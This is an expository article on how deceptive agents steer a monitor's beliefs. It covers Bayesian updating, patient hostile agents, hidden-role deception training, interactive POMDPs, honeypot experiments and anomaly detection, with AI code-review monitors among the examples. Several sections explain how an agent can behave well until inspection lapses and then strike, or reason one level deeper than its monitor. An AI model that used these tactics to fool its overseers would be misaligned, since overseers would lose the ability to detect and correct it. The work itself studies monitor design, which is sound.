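# Adversaries who deliberately steer an AI monitor's beliefs about them

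## How a monitor forms beliefs and how an agent can mislead it

A monitor, human or AI, observes an agent without knowing its aims and decides how far to trust, restrict or inspect it. For example, an AI developer may use one language model to review the actions of another that writes its code, an auditor may examine a firm's accounts, or a security service may vet a recruit. Each monitor has to infer the agent's aims from its actions. An agent that understands how the monitor does this can choose its behaviour to lead the monitor to a false conclusion.

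In game theory, an agent's type is everything private about it that shapes its behaviour, including its aims, abilities and beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 for games in which the players are unsure whom they are facing, and computer scientists later adopted the idea. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a procedure in which the observer starts with a list of possible types and a prior, the probability it gives each type before it has seen anything. Each type comes with a prediction of how such an agent would act, and after every action the observer shifts probability towards the types that predicted the action better. This often identifies the right type after only a few observations, provided that the true type, or one close enough to it, is on the list. Most of the trouble with deceptive agents arises when the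 list has no such type.

### Bayes' rule and ten good observations

Bayes' rule fixes how much probability to move. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the rule in a form that, for a monitor deciding between a hostile and an honest agent, reads:

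posterior odds of hostility = (probability of the observation if hostile ÷ probability of the observation if honest) × prior odds of hostility

The two probabilities in the bracket are likelihoods, and their quotient is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. The posterior odds after one observation become the prior odds for the next, so a monitor with ten observations multiplies its original prior odds by ten ratios. The monitor's belief at any moment is the set of probabilities it holds.

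Suppose that one agent in ten is hostile. The monitor assumes that a hostile agent behaves well 50% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time, since honest agents also make mistakes. One good observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, which cuts the odds of hostility nearly in half and lowers the probability from 10% to 5.5%. A bad observation would have a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10, and would raise the probability from 10% to 53%. Ten good observations in a row apply the 0.53 ratio ten times, which multiplies the original odds by about 0.0016 and lowers the probability of hostility to 0.018%, or roughly one in 5,500.

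Now suppose that hostile agents in fact always behave well until they strike. The probability of a good observation from a hostile agent is then 100%, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, and each good observation slightly raises the odds of hostility.

| Good observations in a row | Monitor's probability of hostility | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.45% | 12.6% |
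| 10 | 0.018% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.00003% | 23.7% |

After ten observations the correct probability is about 16%, more than 800 times the monitor's. It exceeds the 10% prior because honest agents slip one time in twenty, which makes a spotless record slightly suspicious. If honest agents never slipped either, the record would carry no information and the probability would stay at 10%.

### Where the error lies

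A head count confirms the monitor's arithmetic. In a population of 1,000 hostile and 9,000 honest agents, about 5,390 of the honest ones will get through ten observations without a lapse. If hostile agents behaved well half the time, about one of the 1,000 would also get through, and one in some 5,400 is the monitor's 0.018%. But if all 1,000 get through, the hostile share of the unblemished agents is 1,000 in 6,390, or 16%. The two counts differ only in the assumption about what hostile agents do. Bayes' rule does not supply that assumption. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* explains that the rule removes subjectivity from the updating but not from the probabilities that go into it.

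The same monitor also ranks agents in the wrong order. It ends up assigning a 0.34% probability of hostility to an honest agent that slips once in ten observations, about nineteen times the probability it assigns to a hostile agent that never slips.

The monitor can reach the wrong probability even if hostile agents behave well 50% of the time on average, as it assumed. Suppose half of all hostile agents always behave well and the other half never do. The average is still 50%, but after ten good observations the correct probability that the agent is hostile is 8.5%. The monitor may multiply the ratios only if the observations are conditionally independent, meaning that once the agent's type is given, one observation carries no information about the next (MIT OpenCourseWare). That condition fails here because a single decision to look good can produce all ten good observations, which makes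 them closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Witnesses pose a milder version of this problem. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, rates derived from experiments with simulated crimes. It adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because so much agreement suggests that the line-up is biased.

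A monitor can make the same allowance by assuming that one hostile agent in a hundred is patient, meaning that it never slips before it strikes. The monitor's estimate of the probability that an agent is hostile then falls to about 0.2% after ten good observations and climbs to 16% after a hundred. This is an improvement, but it depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure. Unlike a biased line-up, a hostile agent can become patient because it has worked out how rarely the monitor expects patience, so the share of patient agents in the past may be a poor guide to the next one.

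Good behaviour has no fixed meaning for a monitor. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay on signalling models, argues that a signal's meaning in these models is how it changes the receiver's probabilities, which depends on the conditions under which senders send it. Once hostile agents behave well as reliably as honest ones, good behaviour is no longer evidence of honesty, but the monitor in the example still treats it as if it were.

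### Concealment, accident and deception

A monitor can end up with a poor belief for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. One is that the agent hides information. If it keeps eight of its ten tasks out of sight, the monitor has two good observations and a probability of 3%. That belief is vaguer than it might be, but it stays nearer to the prior and the monitor can see how little it has to go on. (If the agent picks which two tasks to show, and the monitor takes them for a fair sample, concealment has turned into deception.)

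Random error can also cause a false belief without deception. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives two examples. In one, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. In the other, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. Similarly, an AI system's false statement may be a hallucination, which serves no purpose, or a tactic. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three observable marks of a tactic: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes the receiver's behavior in ways that controlled experiments can measure. These tests need repeated cases, which seriously limits their use against an agent that deceives its monitor only once.

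What remains is behaviour that the agent chooses for its effect on the observer. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built this directly into a learning system. Their agents play a game in which a "red" player must find and kill a general without the other players, who cannot see its team, working out who it is. For each possible action the red agent estimates the factor by which an observer's belief in its true role would change:

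ρ = (probability of the action given the agent's true role) ÷ (probability of the action averaged over all roles, each weighted by the observer's current belief)

During training, the agent receives a bonus of −log ρ on top of its ordinary reward, so it gains by lowering the observer's belief in the truth. With the numbers from the ten-observation example, a hostile agent's first good act has ρ = 0.50 ÷ (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.55 and adds 0.59 to its reward (using natural logarithms). A bad act has ρ = 5.3 and reduces its reward by 1.66. The bonus is almost zero when the observer already knows the agent's role, and the agent has no reason to pretend when nobody can see it. Aitchison and colleagues found that agents with this bonus misled the others and also did better at the game itself.

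### A definition of strategic deception

Strategic deception is choosing behaviour in order to give an observer a false belief from which the deceiver gains. To apply such a definition to AI systems one needs a sense of "belief" and "in order to" that does not depend on settling what goes on in a machine's mind. Ward and colleagues supply one. On their account an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition when three conditions hold:

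1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention can both be defined by behaviour. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if the effect was the reason for its choice. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) turns this definition of intention into a practical test, which asks whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. A hostile agent that behaves well only to escape inspection would stop behaving well if it were certain never to be inspected, so by this test it intends to escape inspection.

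An agent can meet the definition without lying. Starace and colleagues describe a deceptive game character, built from language models and tested on other language models, that used true statements and slanted framing in 95.8% of its successful deceptions. The hostile agent in the ten-observation example also says nothing false, and its good deeds are real. It practises masquerade, which means imitating a type that the monitor treats more favourably.

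The main example in Ward and colleagues is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 90% and weak with probability 10%, and only the defender knows which. It gains 2 points if the enemy does not attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak defender means retreating. The enemy attacks only defenders who retreat, so a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for standing its ground. It therefore stands its ground, as a strong one does. Since both types do the same thing, seeing a defender stand its ground has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the enemy's probability that the defender is strong correctly stays at 90%. The enemy knows the defender's strategy, makes no error, and holds back because that is the better bet, yet it is deceived one time in ten. With accurate likelihoods, the monitor would have believed 16% instead of 0.02%, but a monitor that trusts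 an agent at 16% will still sometimes trust a hostile one.

Some definitions of deception leave out intention. Chen and colleagues ask only whether a signal leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, and to a reasonable response to that belief which benefits the sender. *Formalizing Deception*, an essay posted online, leaves out the sender as well. In its example, a police officer, Alice, interrogates a suspect, Bob, and must convict him or let him go. Alice wants the right verdict, while Bob wants to walk free whether or not he is guilty. The essay adds an imaginary ally, Judy, who shares Alice's goal, knows the truth about Bob and can foresee how each observation will sway Alice. An observation is deceptive if Judy would prefer to erase it from Alice's memory before Alice decides.

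When the agent is hostile, Judy would wipe the ten good observations from the memory of the monitor that assumed 50%, because without them it would put the probability of hostility at 10% instead of 0.02%. She would let a monitor with the correct likelihoods keep them, because they raise its estimate to 16%. By Judy's test, then, the same behaviour is deceptive towards one observer and informative to another. The essay acknowledges that the test also counts an honest suspect's awkward truth, such as having been the last person seen with the victim, as deceptive if it misleads Alice, but does not count a lie that steers her to the right verdict. The test is a good measure of the harm to the monitor, but Ward's definition is a better guide to what the agent is doing.

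### Theory of mind and depth of reasoning

To choose behaviour for its effect on an observer, an agent needs some idea of how the observer thinks. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to represent what another party believes and wants, and to predict its behaviour from that. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 in work on chimpanzees. People use this ability when they lie. The experiments in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* found that people fit their lies to their audience even when the audience's beliefs differ from their own.

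Depth of reasoning counts the layers of "it believes that I believe" that arise because the other party may have theory of mind too. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) starts the count at −1, for a party that only reacts and treats the actions of others as part of its environment. A party at depth 0 has beliefs about the other party but does not attribute beliefs to it. Economists more often use the level-k model, in which level 0 acts without strategy and each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. The two scales are much the same, except that level-k numbers are one higher.

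| Depth | Level-k | In the ten-observation example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | An agent that behaves well half the time, whoever is watching |
| 0 | 1 | The monitor that infers the agent's type and arrives at 0.02% |
| 1 | 2 | An agent that behaves well because it foresees the monitor's inference |
| 2 | 3 | A monitor that expects the agent to do so |

Alon and colleagues define deception as requiring the deceiver to reason more deeply than its victim. This seems too strict, because in the war game the enemy understands the weak defender's strategy perfectly and is still deceived. But far worse errors are possible when one party does reason more deeply, because the other may be almost certain of something false, as the monitor at 0.02% is.

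### From belief to decision

A monitor forms beliefs in order to decide how to act. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly. At each step it takes an action, the state may change with known probabilities, and the decision-maker receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and the action. It updates its belief about the state by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest total expected reward, immediate and future, usually discounting later rewards. For a monitor, the hidden state is the agent's type, the observations are the agent's behaviour, and the actions are to trust, restrict or inspect. The value of an inspection in this model can include what the monitor will learn from it. But the model treats the link between state and observation as fixed,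 like the error rate of a thermometer, and a strategic agent can change that link whenever doing so benefits it.

A belief-based defence sets the monitor's response according to its current belief about the agent's type. Suppose the monitor loses 1 unit by inspecting and 100 if a strike succeeds, and that an inspection always stops a strike. If it considers only the next step, the monitor should inspect whenever it puts the probability of hostility above 1%. Under the likelihoods it assumed, that probability falls below 1% after four good observations. An agent that knows this can behave well four times and then strike without being inspected. This is a small example of building a reputation in order to betray it, one of the strategies in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which models trust as reduced monitoring.

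There are three views of what the monitor should do about such an agent. The first is that it should model the agent more deeply, so that its list of agent types includes those with beliefs about the monitor's beliefs. The second is that some agents will always fall outside the list, so the monitor should look for behaviour that none of its models can explain and have a response ready. The third is that the monitor should stop basing its decisions on beliefs the agent can influence, and commit in advance to rules that the agent has to plan around.

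## The view that the monitor should model the agent more deeply

The monitor that arrived at 0.02% treated the agent's actions like coin flips, even though the agent was planning them. On this view, the monitor should model what the agent wants and what the agent believes about the monitor, predict what such an agent would do, and derive its likelihoods from that prediction.

Deeper modeling can stop an agent from exploiting the inspection threshold. A depth-0 monitor stops inspecting after four good acts, and a hostile agent that knows this strikes on the fifth. A depth-2 monitor expects a hostile agent to behave well up to that point, so after four good acts it still puts the probability of hostility at 12%. Inspection is worthwhile above 1%, so the monitor keeps inspecting and the strike fails.

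The LessWrong essay *A ToM inspired agenda for AI safety research* suggests that theory of mind helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to recognise a pattern of hostile intent, whereas attackers have to sustain a deception and adapt it to the victim, which is arguably harder. The essay presents this as a conjecture to be tested by experiment. It is plausible for an agent that has to keep up an elaborate story, but much less so for one that only has to do its job properly until it attacks.

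### The interactive POMDP

An ordinary POMDP has no separate place for another decision-maker, whose actions enter only as noise in the way the world changes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced the noise with explicit models of the other party and called the result an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. For a monitor i that watches an agent j, it has six components, ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩:

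- ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ is the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a state of the physical world with a model of the agent.
- A = Aᵢ × Aⱼ is the set of joint actions, one by the monitor and one by the agent.
- Tᵢ gives the probability that the world moves from one physical state to another, given both actions.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations the monitor can make.
- Oᵢ gives the probability of each observation, given the new physical state and both actions.
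- Rᵢ is the monitor's reward.

The models in Mⱼ are either subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model predicts behaviour without reference to goals. For example, it may give every action the same probability or assume that actions occur with fixed but unknown frequencies. The model of the hostile agent that behaves well 50% of the time is subintentional. An intentional model describes a decision-maker using a belief, bⱼ, and a "frame", which covers everything else that affects the agent's choices, such as its possible actions, what it can observe and what it wants. To predict an intentional agent, the monitor solves the agent's decision problem from the agent's point of view.

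Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that neither party can directly observe or alter the other's model, so an agent can change the monitor's beliefs only by doing something the monitor observes. The agents in the previous section deceived in this way.

The agent's belief may itself concern the monitor, including what the monitor believes about the agent, and so on without end. Nobody can compute with infinitely many layers, except in special cases, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up and stop at a chosen "strategy level" l:

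ISᵢ,₀ = S

ISᵢ,₁ = S × Mⱼ,₀

ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

At level 0, a party has beliefs only about the world. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other party, and each further level adds another layer of beliefs about the other party's beliefs. The set of models at any level includes all the simpler ones, so a level-3 monitor can still consider that the agent may simply act at random. "Strategy level" and "depth of reasoning" count essentially the same layers.

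### Updating a belief about someone else's belief

After each step the monitor revises its belief about the world and about the agent together. Writing θⱼ for the agent's type (its belief plus its frame) and using a prime for values after the step, the rule for intentional models is:

bᵢ′(s′, θⱼ′) = β Σ bᵢ(s, θⱼ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ) Tᵢ(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

The sums run, from left to right, over the earlier interactive states in which the agent has the same frame, over the actions the agent may have taken, and over the observations it may have made. The constant β makes the probabilities add up to 1. The calculation has three parts:

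1. Predict the action. For each type on its list, the monitor works out which actions are best given the belief it attributes to that type. The best actions share the probability equally, and all others get zero. This supplies Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ).
2. Weigh by the observation. The monitor multiplies by the probability that the world would have changed as supposed and produced what the monitor saw, which is Tᵢ times Oᵢ.
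3. Update the attributed belief. The monitor cannot see what the agent saw, so it goes through each possibility, weights it by Oⱼ, and applies Bayes' rule on the agent's behalf. The term τ is 1 if that calculation leads from the agent's old belief to the new one, and 0 if it does not.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the rule with a game in which two players each face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A player can open a door or listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Suppose neither player knows where the tiger is, each knows this about the other, and the first player listens and hears a growl on the left. It now believes there is an 85% chance the tiger is on the left. It also infers that the second player, being equally ignorant, must have listened too, and calculates a 74.5% chance that the second player also thinks the tiger is more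 likely on the left.

Keeping track of the other player's belief makes its next move easier to predict. In one three-step version of the game, a level-1 player with two steps to go puts the probability that the other will listen again at 96.6%, while a player that treats the other as noise can only put it at 80%. The level-1 player can therefore make better choices and expect a higher reward. But the other player in this game is exactly the kind of decision-maker that the model describes.

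### One good act at depth 0 and at depth 1

The same calculation works for the monitor in the previous section. As before, one agent in ten is hostile and honest agents behave well 95% of the time. The physical state is now whether the monitor is watching, which the monitor knows and the agent does not. A hostile agent gains 1 unit by misbehaving unwatched and loses 4 if the monitor is watching. The agent assigns a probability w to being watched, which starts at 50%. The expected value of misbehaving is (1 − w) − 4w, or 1 − 5w, so a hostile agent misbehaves only when w is below 20%.

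The monitor watches, and the agent behaves well. A depth-0 monitor applies its fixed 50% and lowers the probability of hostility from 10% to 5.5%. A depth-1 monitor goes through the three parts of the update:

1. With w at 50%, misbehaving would be worth −1.5 to a hostile agent, so the monitor predicts good behaviour with certainty.
2. The hostile hypothesis gets a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the honest one 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability of hostility rises to 10.5%.
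3. Suppose agents expect feedback on their work 80% of the time when the monitor is watching and 10% of the time when it is not. If feedback comes, a hostile agent's w rises to 89%. If none comes, w falls to 18%, just below the point at which misbehaviour pays.

The third part lets the depth-1 monitor predict when good behaviour will become informative, which the depth-0 monitor cannot do. If the monitor gives feedback, a hostile agent will go on behaving well, so another good act will carry almost no information. If the monitor keeps watching but withholds feedback, a hostile agent will think it is unobserved and misbehave. A second good act would then rule out hostility, and a bad one would raise its probability to 70%. Probably the best argument for deeper modelling is that it shows the monitor which tests are worth running, as well as correcting its likelihoods.

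### Messages that may be insincere

Most agents can talk as well as act, and what they say about their own work is evidence too. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, extended the I-POMDP to cover this. In a Communicative I-POMDP, sending a message is an action and receiving one is an observation. The term Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ) in the update becomes Pr(mⱼ, aⱼ | θⱼ), the probability that an agent with these aims and beliefs would send this message while taking this action. Gmytrasiewicz treats this term as the measure of the speaker's sincerity and derives it from the speaker's interests:

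Pr(m, a | θ) = exp[λU(m, a)] ÷ Σ exp[λU(m′, a′)]

U is the speaker's expected reward from a message and an action, and the sum covers all the combinations available to the speaker. When λ is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and when λ is large, it almost always chooses the combination with the highest expected reward. The listener therefore assumes the speaker is honest only to the extent that honesty increases that reward. The listener also has to consider how well informed the speaker is. If a friend says it is 45 degrees outside when you expected about 60, he may be playing a prank, or his weather app may be set to another city.

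A listener at the bottom of the hierarchy has no model of the speaker, so it takes a message literally and mixes it into its beliefs with a fixed weight. A speaker one level up can exploit this, and a listener one level above that speaker can allow for that exploitation.

Gmytrasiewicz works through a version of the tiger game in which growls are only 60% accurate. A player that has heard two growls on the left assigns a 69% probability to the tiger being there. If a partner known to be sincere then reports a belief based on one growl from the left, the probability rises to 77%, as if the player had heard a third growl itself. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a full analysis of deception to future work, but the arithmetic is easy to extend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the partner is hostile and reports the opposite of what it heard. The likelihood ratio of the message falls from 0.60 ÷ 0.40 =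 1.5 to 0.58 ÷ 0.42 = 1.38, and the player ends up at 76%. If the chance of hostility were 50%, the message would provide no evidence, and above 50% it would be evidence that the tiger is on the right.

The message also lowers the player's estimate that the partner is hostile, from 10% to 8.7%, because it agrees with what the player heard. A message that disagreed would have raised the estimate to 11.5%. This test for lying is weak, and it works only because the hostile partner always lies. A partner that plans further ahead will lie only when the player cannot check. Gmytrasiewicz advises out-thinking such a partner by reasoning at a greater depth or planning further into the future.

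### A buyer that bluffs and a seller that stops listening

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates what happens when both sides take this advice. A buyer first walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it. The buyer's reward is the value of the fruit minus the distance walked. A seller sees the choice and the distances but not the buyer's tastes, and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one of them. The values of the two fruits to the buyer add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Like a monitor, the seller has to infer a hidden type from behaviour, and the buyer gains if the seller infers wrongly.

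| Depth | Party | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the fruit that is worth more after the walk |
| 0 | Seller | Infers the buyer's tastes from its choice and charges accordingly |
| 1 | Buyer | Sometimes takes a nearby fruit it does not want, so that the other becomes cheaper |
| 2 | Seller | Disregards choices that a bluffing buyer would make in any case |
| 3 | Buyer | Finds little room for new tricks and acts much like the depth-1 buyer |

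Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A buyer that ignores the seller walks to the orange and gains 0.5. Only a buyer who values oranges above 9 would walk that far, so the seller charges about 9 for the next orange, and the buyer gains another 0.5 by buying it. If the buyer walks to the apple instead, it loses 0.5. But if the seller then charges about 5 for each fruit, the buyer gains 4.5 by buying an orange, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

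The depth-2 seller knows that a buyer will take a very close apple whatever the buyer's tastes, so the seller learns nothing from that choice and sets the same price for both fruits. A buyer that walks a long way for an apple still gives the seller strong evidence that it prefers apples, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the orange. The seller has learned which observations to trust, as the depth-1 monitor did when it considered withholding feedback.

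In the hidden-role game of the previous section, Aitchison and colleagues had to reward their agents for misleading observers. The buyers and sellers here only maximise their earnings, which leads to both deception and scepticism once each can model the other. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind produces deception only when the two parties also want different things.

The most encouraging result for the monitor is how well the depth-2 seller does against a depth-3 buyer. It has no model of such a buyer, yet its expectations are much less wrong than those of a depth-0 seller facing a depth-1 buyer, and it loses less by being one step behind. Alon and colleagues suggest that the gains from extra depth level off, at least in settings like theirs. The setting matters because a buyer with a single choice between two fruits cannot invent many new tricks, while an agent that writes software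 or runs a business has far more room to do so.

### Decoys for computer intruders

The closest thing to a practical test of the I-POMDP comes from computer security. A honeypot is a decoy computer that holds nothing of value and records what intruders do on it. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2021), in *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, put a level-1 I-POMDP in charge of one. Its task was to infer whether an intruder was the type that steals private data, tampers with critical data, or wants a permanent foothold. It modelled each type as a level-0 planner with beliefs about what the computer contained, and it could plant or remove decoy files during the attack.

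The experiment compared this defender with two common kinds of honeypot over 30 simulated attacks, with the intruder's type drawn at random each time. Intruders stayed for an average of 5.81 steps with the I-POMDP defender, 4.42 on a honeypot with no decoys, and 2.93 on one with every decoy in place from the start. The I-POMDP defender was also the best at identifying intruders, and its belief often settled on the correct type within six steps. The honeypot without decoys had only vague evidence from system logs. When all the decoys were out at once, intruders came across files of the wrong kind, grew suspicious and left. The I-POMDP defender first estimated what the intruder was looking for, then planted matching files and replaced them if the estimate was wrong. It also did better than the other two on a real computer under scripted attack, though it never became fully certain of the intruder's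 type.

These intruders suited the defender well because they followed exactly the policies it attributed to them and did not suspect deception. In a variation, Shinde and colleagues raised the defender to level 2 and had it assume that intruders believed there was a 10% chance of decoys. The intruders then often left quickly.

In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) went further and matched a level-3 defender against level-2 attackers, with 100 simulations for each kind of attacker. Rational attackers worked out that they were on a honeypot and left after 2.37 steps on average, having shown little of what they could do. Attackers with two common human biases stayed for 6.26 steps and carried out their whole attack.

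One of these biases is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their situation. In the study's example, an active defender protects critical computers but has no reason to protect a honeypot. If nobody responds to an intrusion on a honeypot, a rational attacker learns nothing about whether the defender is active or passive, and keeps the probability of a passive defender at 50%. A biased attacker ignores the type of computer and raises that probability to 67%. The other bias, confirmation bias, makes the attacker slow to correct the mistake.

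The level-3 defender reasoned more deeply than both kinds of attacker and had an accurate model of each. This gave it a great deal of influence over the biased attackers. It could predict that the rational attackers would leave, but it could not make them stay. Understanding an agent's beliefs helps a monitor steer it only if the agent makes mistakes or depends on information that the monitor controls.

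More recent work trains language models for the same role. *Playing Along* (2026) describes "double agents", defenders that learn to model an attacker's beliefs accurately so they can mislead the attacker. The paper acknowledges that others could build similar scenarios with the objectives reversed.

### An agent one level deeper

The main objection to this view is that a monitor that reasons to any finite depth cannot model an agent that reasons one level deeper. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent for this reason.

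The gap follows from how the levels are defined. A level-1 monitor has a list of level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent has a model of that monitor, including the list. To add the level-2 agent to its list, the monitor would need a model of the agent that contained a complete copy of the monitor. The copy's list would have to contain the agent, whose model would contain the monitor again. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. A later section covers the general impossibility theorems. A monitor that moves up to level 3 can represent the level-2 agent, but it cannot represent one at level 4.

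The feedback example shows how harmful this can be. Suppose a depth-2 agent knows that monitors sometimes withhold feedback as a test, so it doesn't take silence as a sign that nobody is watching. Its w stays at 50%, and it behaves well a second time. The depth-1 monitor was certain that any hostile agent would misbehave at this point, so it concludes that the agent is honest.

| | After one good act | After a second, without feedback |
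|---|---|---|
| Depth-0 monitor | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Depth-1 monitor | 10.5% | 0% |
| Correct probability if hostile agents have depth 2 | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The more sophisticated monitor ends up with the worse error and cannot correct it, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. It will attribute any later misbehaviour to an honest mistake. Gmytrasiewicz's softer prediction rule avoids the zero. With λ at 10, the depth-1 monitor would end up at 3.4%, which it can revise, but this is no better than the depth-0 monitor's estimate. In the simulations behind the ℵ-IPOMDP, a model discussed in the next section, Alon and colleagues similarly found that depth-0 receivers mistook a scheming depth-1 sender for one that acted at random.

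Defenders of deeper modelling can reply that real opponents do not keep adding levels of reasoning for ever, since people seem to reason through only a step or two on average, and that the gains from each added level shrink, as they did for the depth-3 buyer. Whether these replies hold depends on the opponent and the setting. There is also some evidence that opponents adapt under pressure. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind under evolutionary pressure, and reports that deception drives the emergence of higher levels. If the same holds outside the simulation, designers who add a level to a monitor should not expect its opponents to stay at their current level.

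### Clumsy agents and costly models

A monitor can also reason too deeply for the agent it is watching. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that a guileless partner was trying to trick them, which lost them rewards. According to the buyer and seller study, this happens because an agent that reasons at depth k in these models always assumes its partner reasons at depth exactly k − 1.

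The ten-observation example shows the same effect. Suppose hostile agents behave well only half the time, but a depth-2 monitor assumes they are all patient schemers. After ten good acts, it puts the probability of hostility at 16%, when the correct figure is 0.018%, and it keeps running unnecessary inspections. It makes a worse mistake when an agent behaves badly. Because it assumes a hostile agent would never slip before striking, it treats a single bad act as proof of honesty. Within ten acts, 99.9% of these hostile agents will have misbehaved at least once, and the monitor will have cleared all of those that did.

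A better monitor allows for agents at several depths of reasoning, as the I-POMDP permits. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that an agent is hostile, and assumes that half of all hostile agents are patient and the other half behave well 50% of the time. Ten good acts lower that probability to 8.5%, while a bad first act raises it to 36%. Both are sensible responses. But the monitor now needs figures for how common each depth is among hostile agents, and an agent can adapt to those figures, as in the example of one patient agent in a hundred.

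A longer list also takes more computing. Each model at one level needs its own set of models at the level below, so with M models per level, a level-l I-POMDP requires solving about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. Shinde and colleagues started their honeypot defender with 100 models, which would mean solving about 100 POMDPs at level 1, 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3. Solving even one POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. No algorithm can solve every POMDP that has no limit on steps.

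Approximation makes some of these problems manageable. Shinde and Doshi computed their level-3 defender's strategy in about 16 minutes on an ordinary computer, using a compact representation that exploits the regular structure of their honeypot. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. It scales well, but Shinde and Doshi point out that existing versions list the states one by one, so they can't use a compact representation. Sampling also doesn't remove the layers of nested models, since each sampled model still needs models of its own.

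A monitor that considers only a sample of agent types can miss the dangerous one. If one type in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 100 types will miss it about 90% of the time. The monitor then assigns that type a probability of zero, just as it does to a type that reasons more deeply than its model can represent.

### When every type behaves alike

In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan propose theory of mind as a defence for teams of AI agents that have learned to cooperate by exchanging messages. A member that does not share the team's goal can learn to sabotage the team through its messages. Piazza and Behzadan hope that teammates who model the sender will recognise such messages and discount them.

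A defence of this kind can fail in two ways. First, the sender's reasoning may lie outside the receivers' models, as already described. Second, a saboteur may send exactly the messages that a loyal teammate would send until the one that matters. Before that message, its teammates cannot tell it from a loyal one, however deeply they reason, even if their models are perfect, as the enemy's was in the previous section's war game.

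Deeper modelling gives the monitor the right likelihoods, but when those likelihoods are equal for every type, the monitor can't infer the agent's type from its behaviour. It then has to make the types behave differently by changing what the agent can see, as with the withheld feedback, or what it stands to gain. In the war game, raising a weak defender's payoff for retreating from 1 point to 3 would make it retreat, and the enemy could then tell the two types apart from a single move.

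## The view that the monitor should look for behaviour its models cannot explain

However many levels a monitor adds to its model of the agent, it can still meet an agent that reasons one level deeper. Alon and colleagues accept this limit but argue that a shallow monitor can notice when an agent's behaviour fits none of its models, even if it cannot work out why. It can then respond in a way that makes deception unprofitable. They compare the monitor to the guards of an ant colony. A parasite that looks like an ant may get past the guards, but it feasts instead of working, and the guards can act on that without understanding the disguise.

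The idea comes partly from computer security, where intrusion detection systems look for account activity that doesn't match the owner's usual behaviour. Many of these systems learn from labelled examples, which helps an intruder who knows what they look for. The tests that Alon and colleagues propose need only the monitor's own models of agents, so a monitor can apply them to new tricks. The researchers also assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the tests work.

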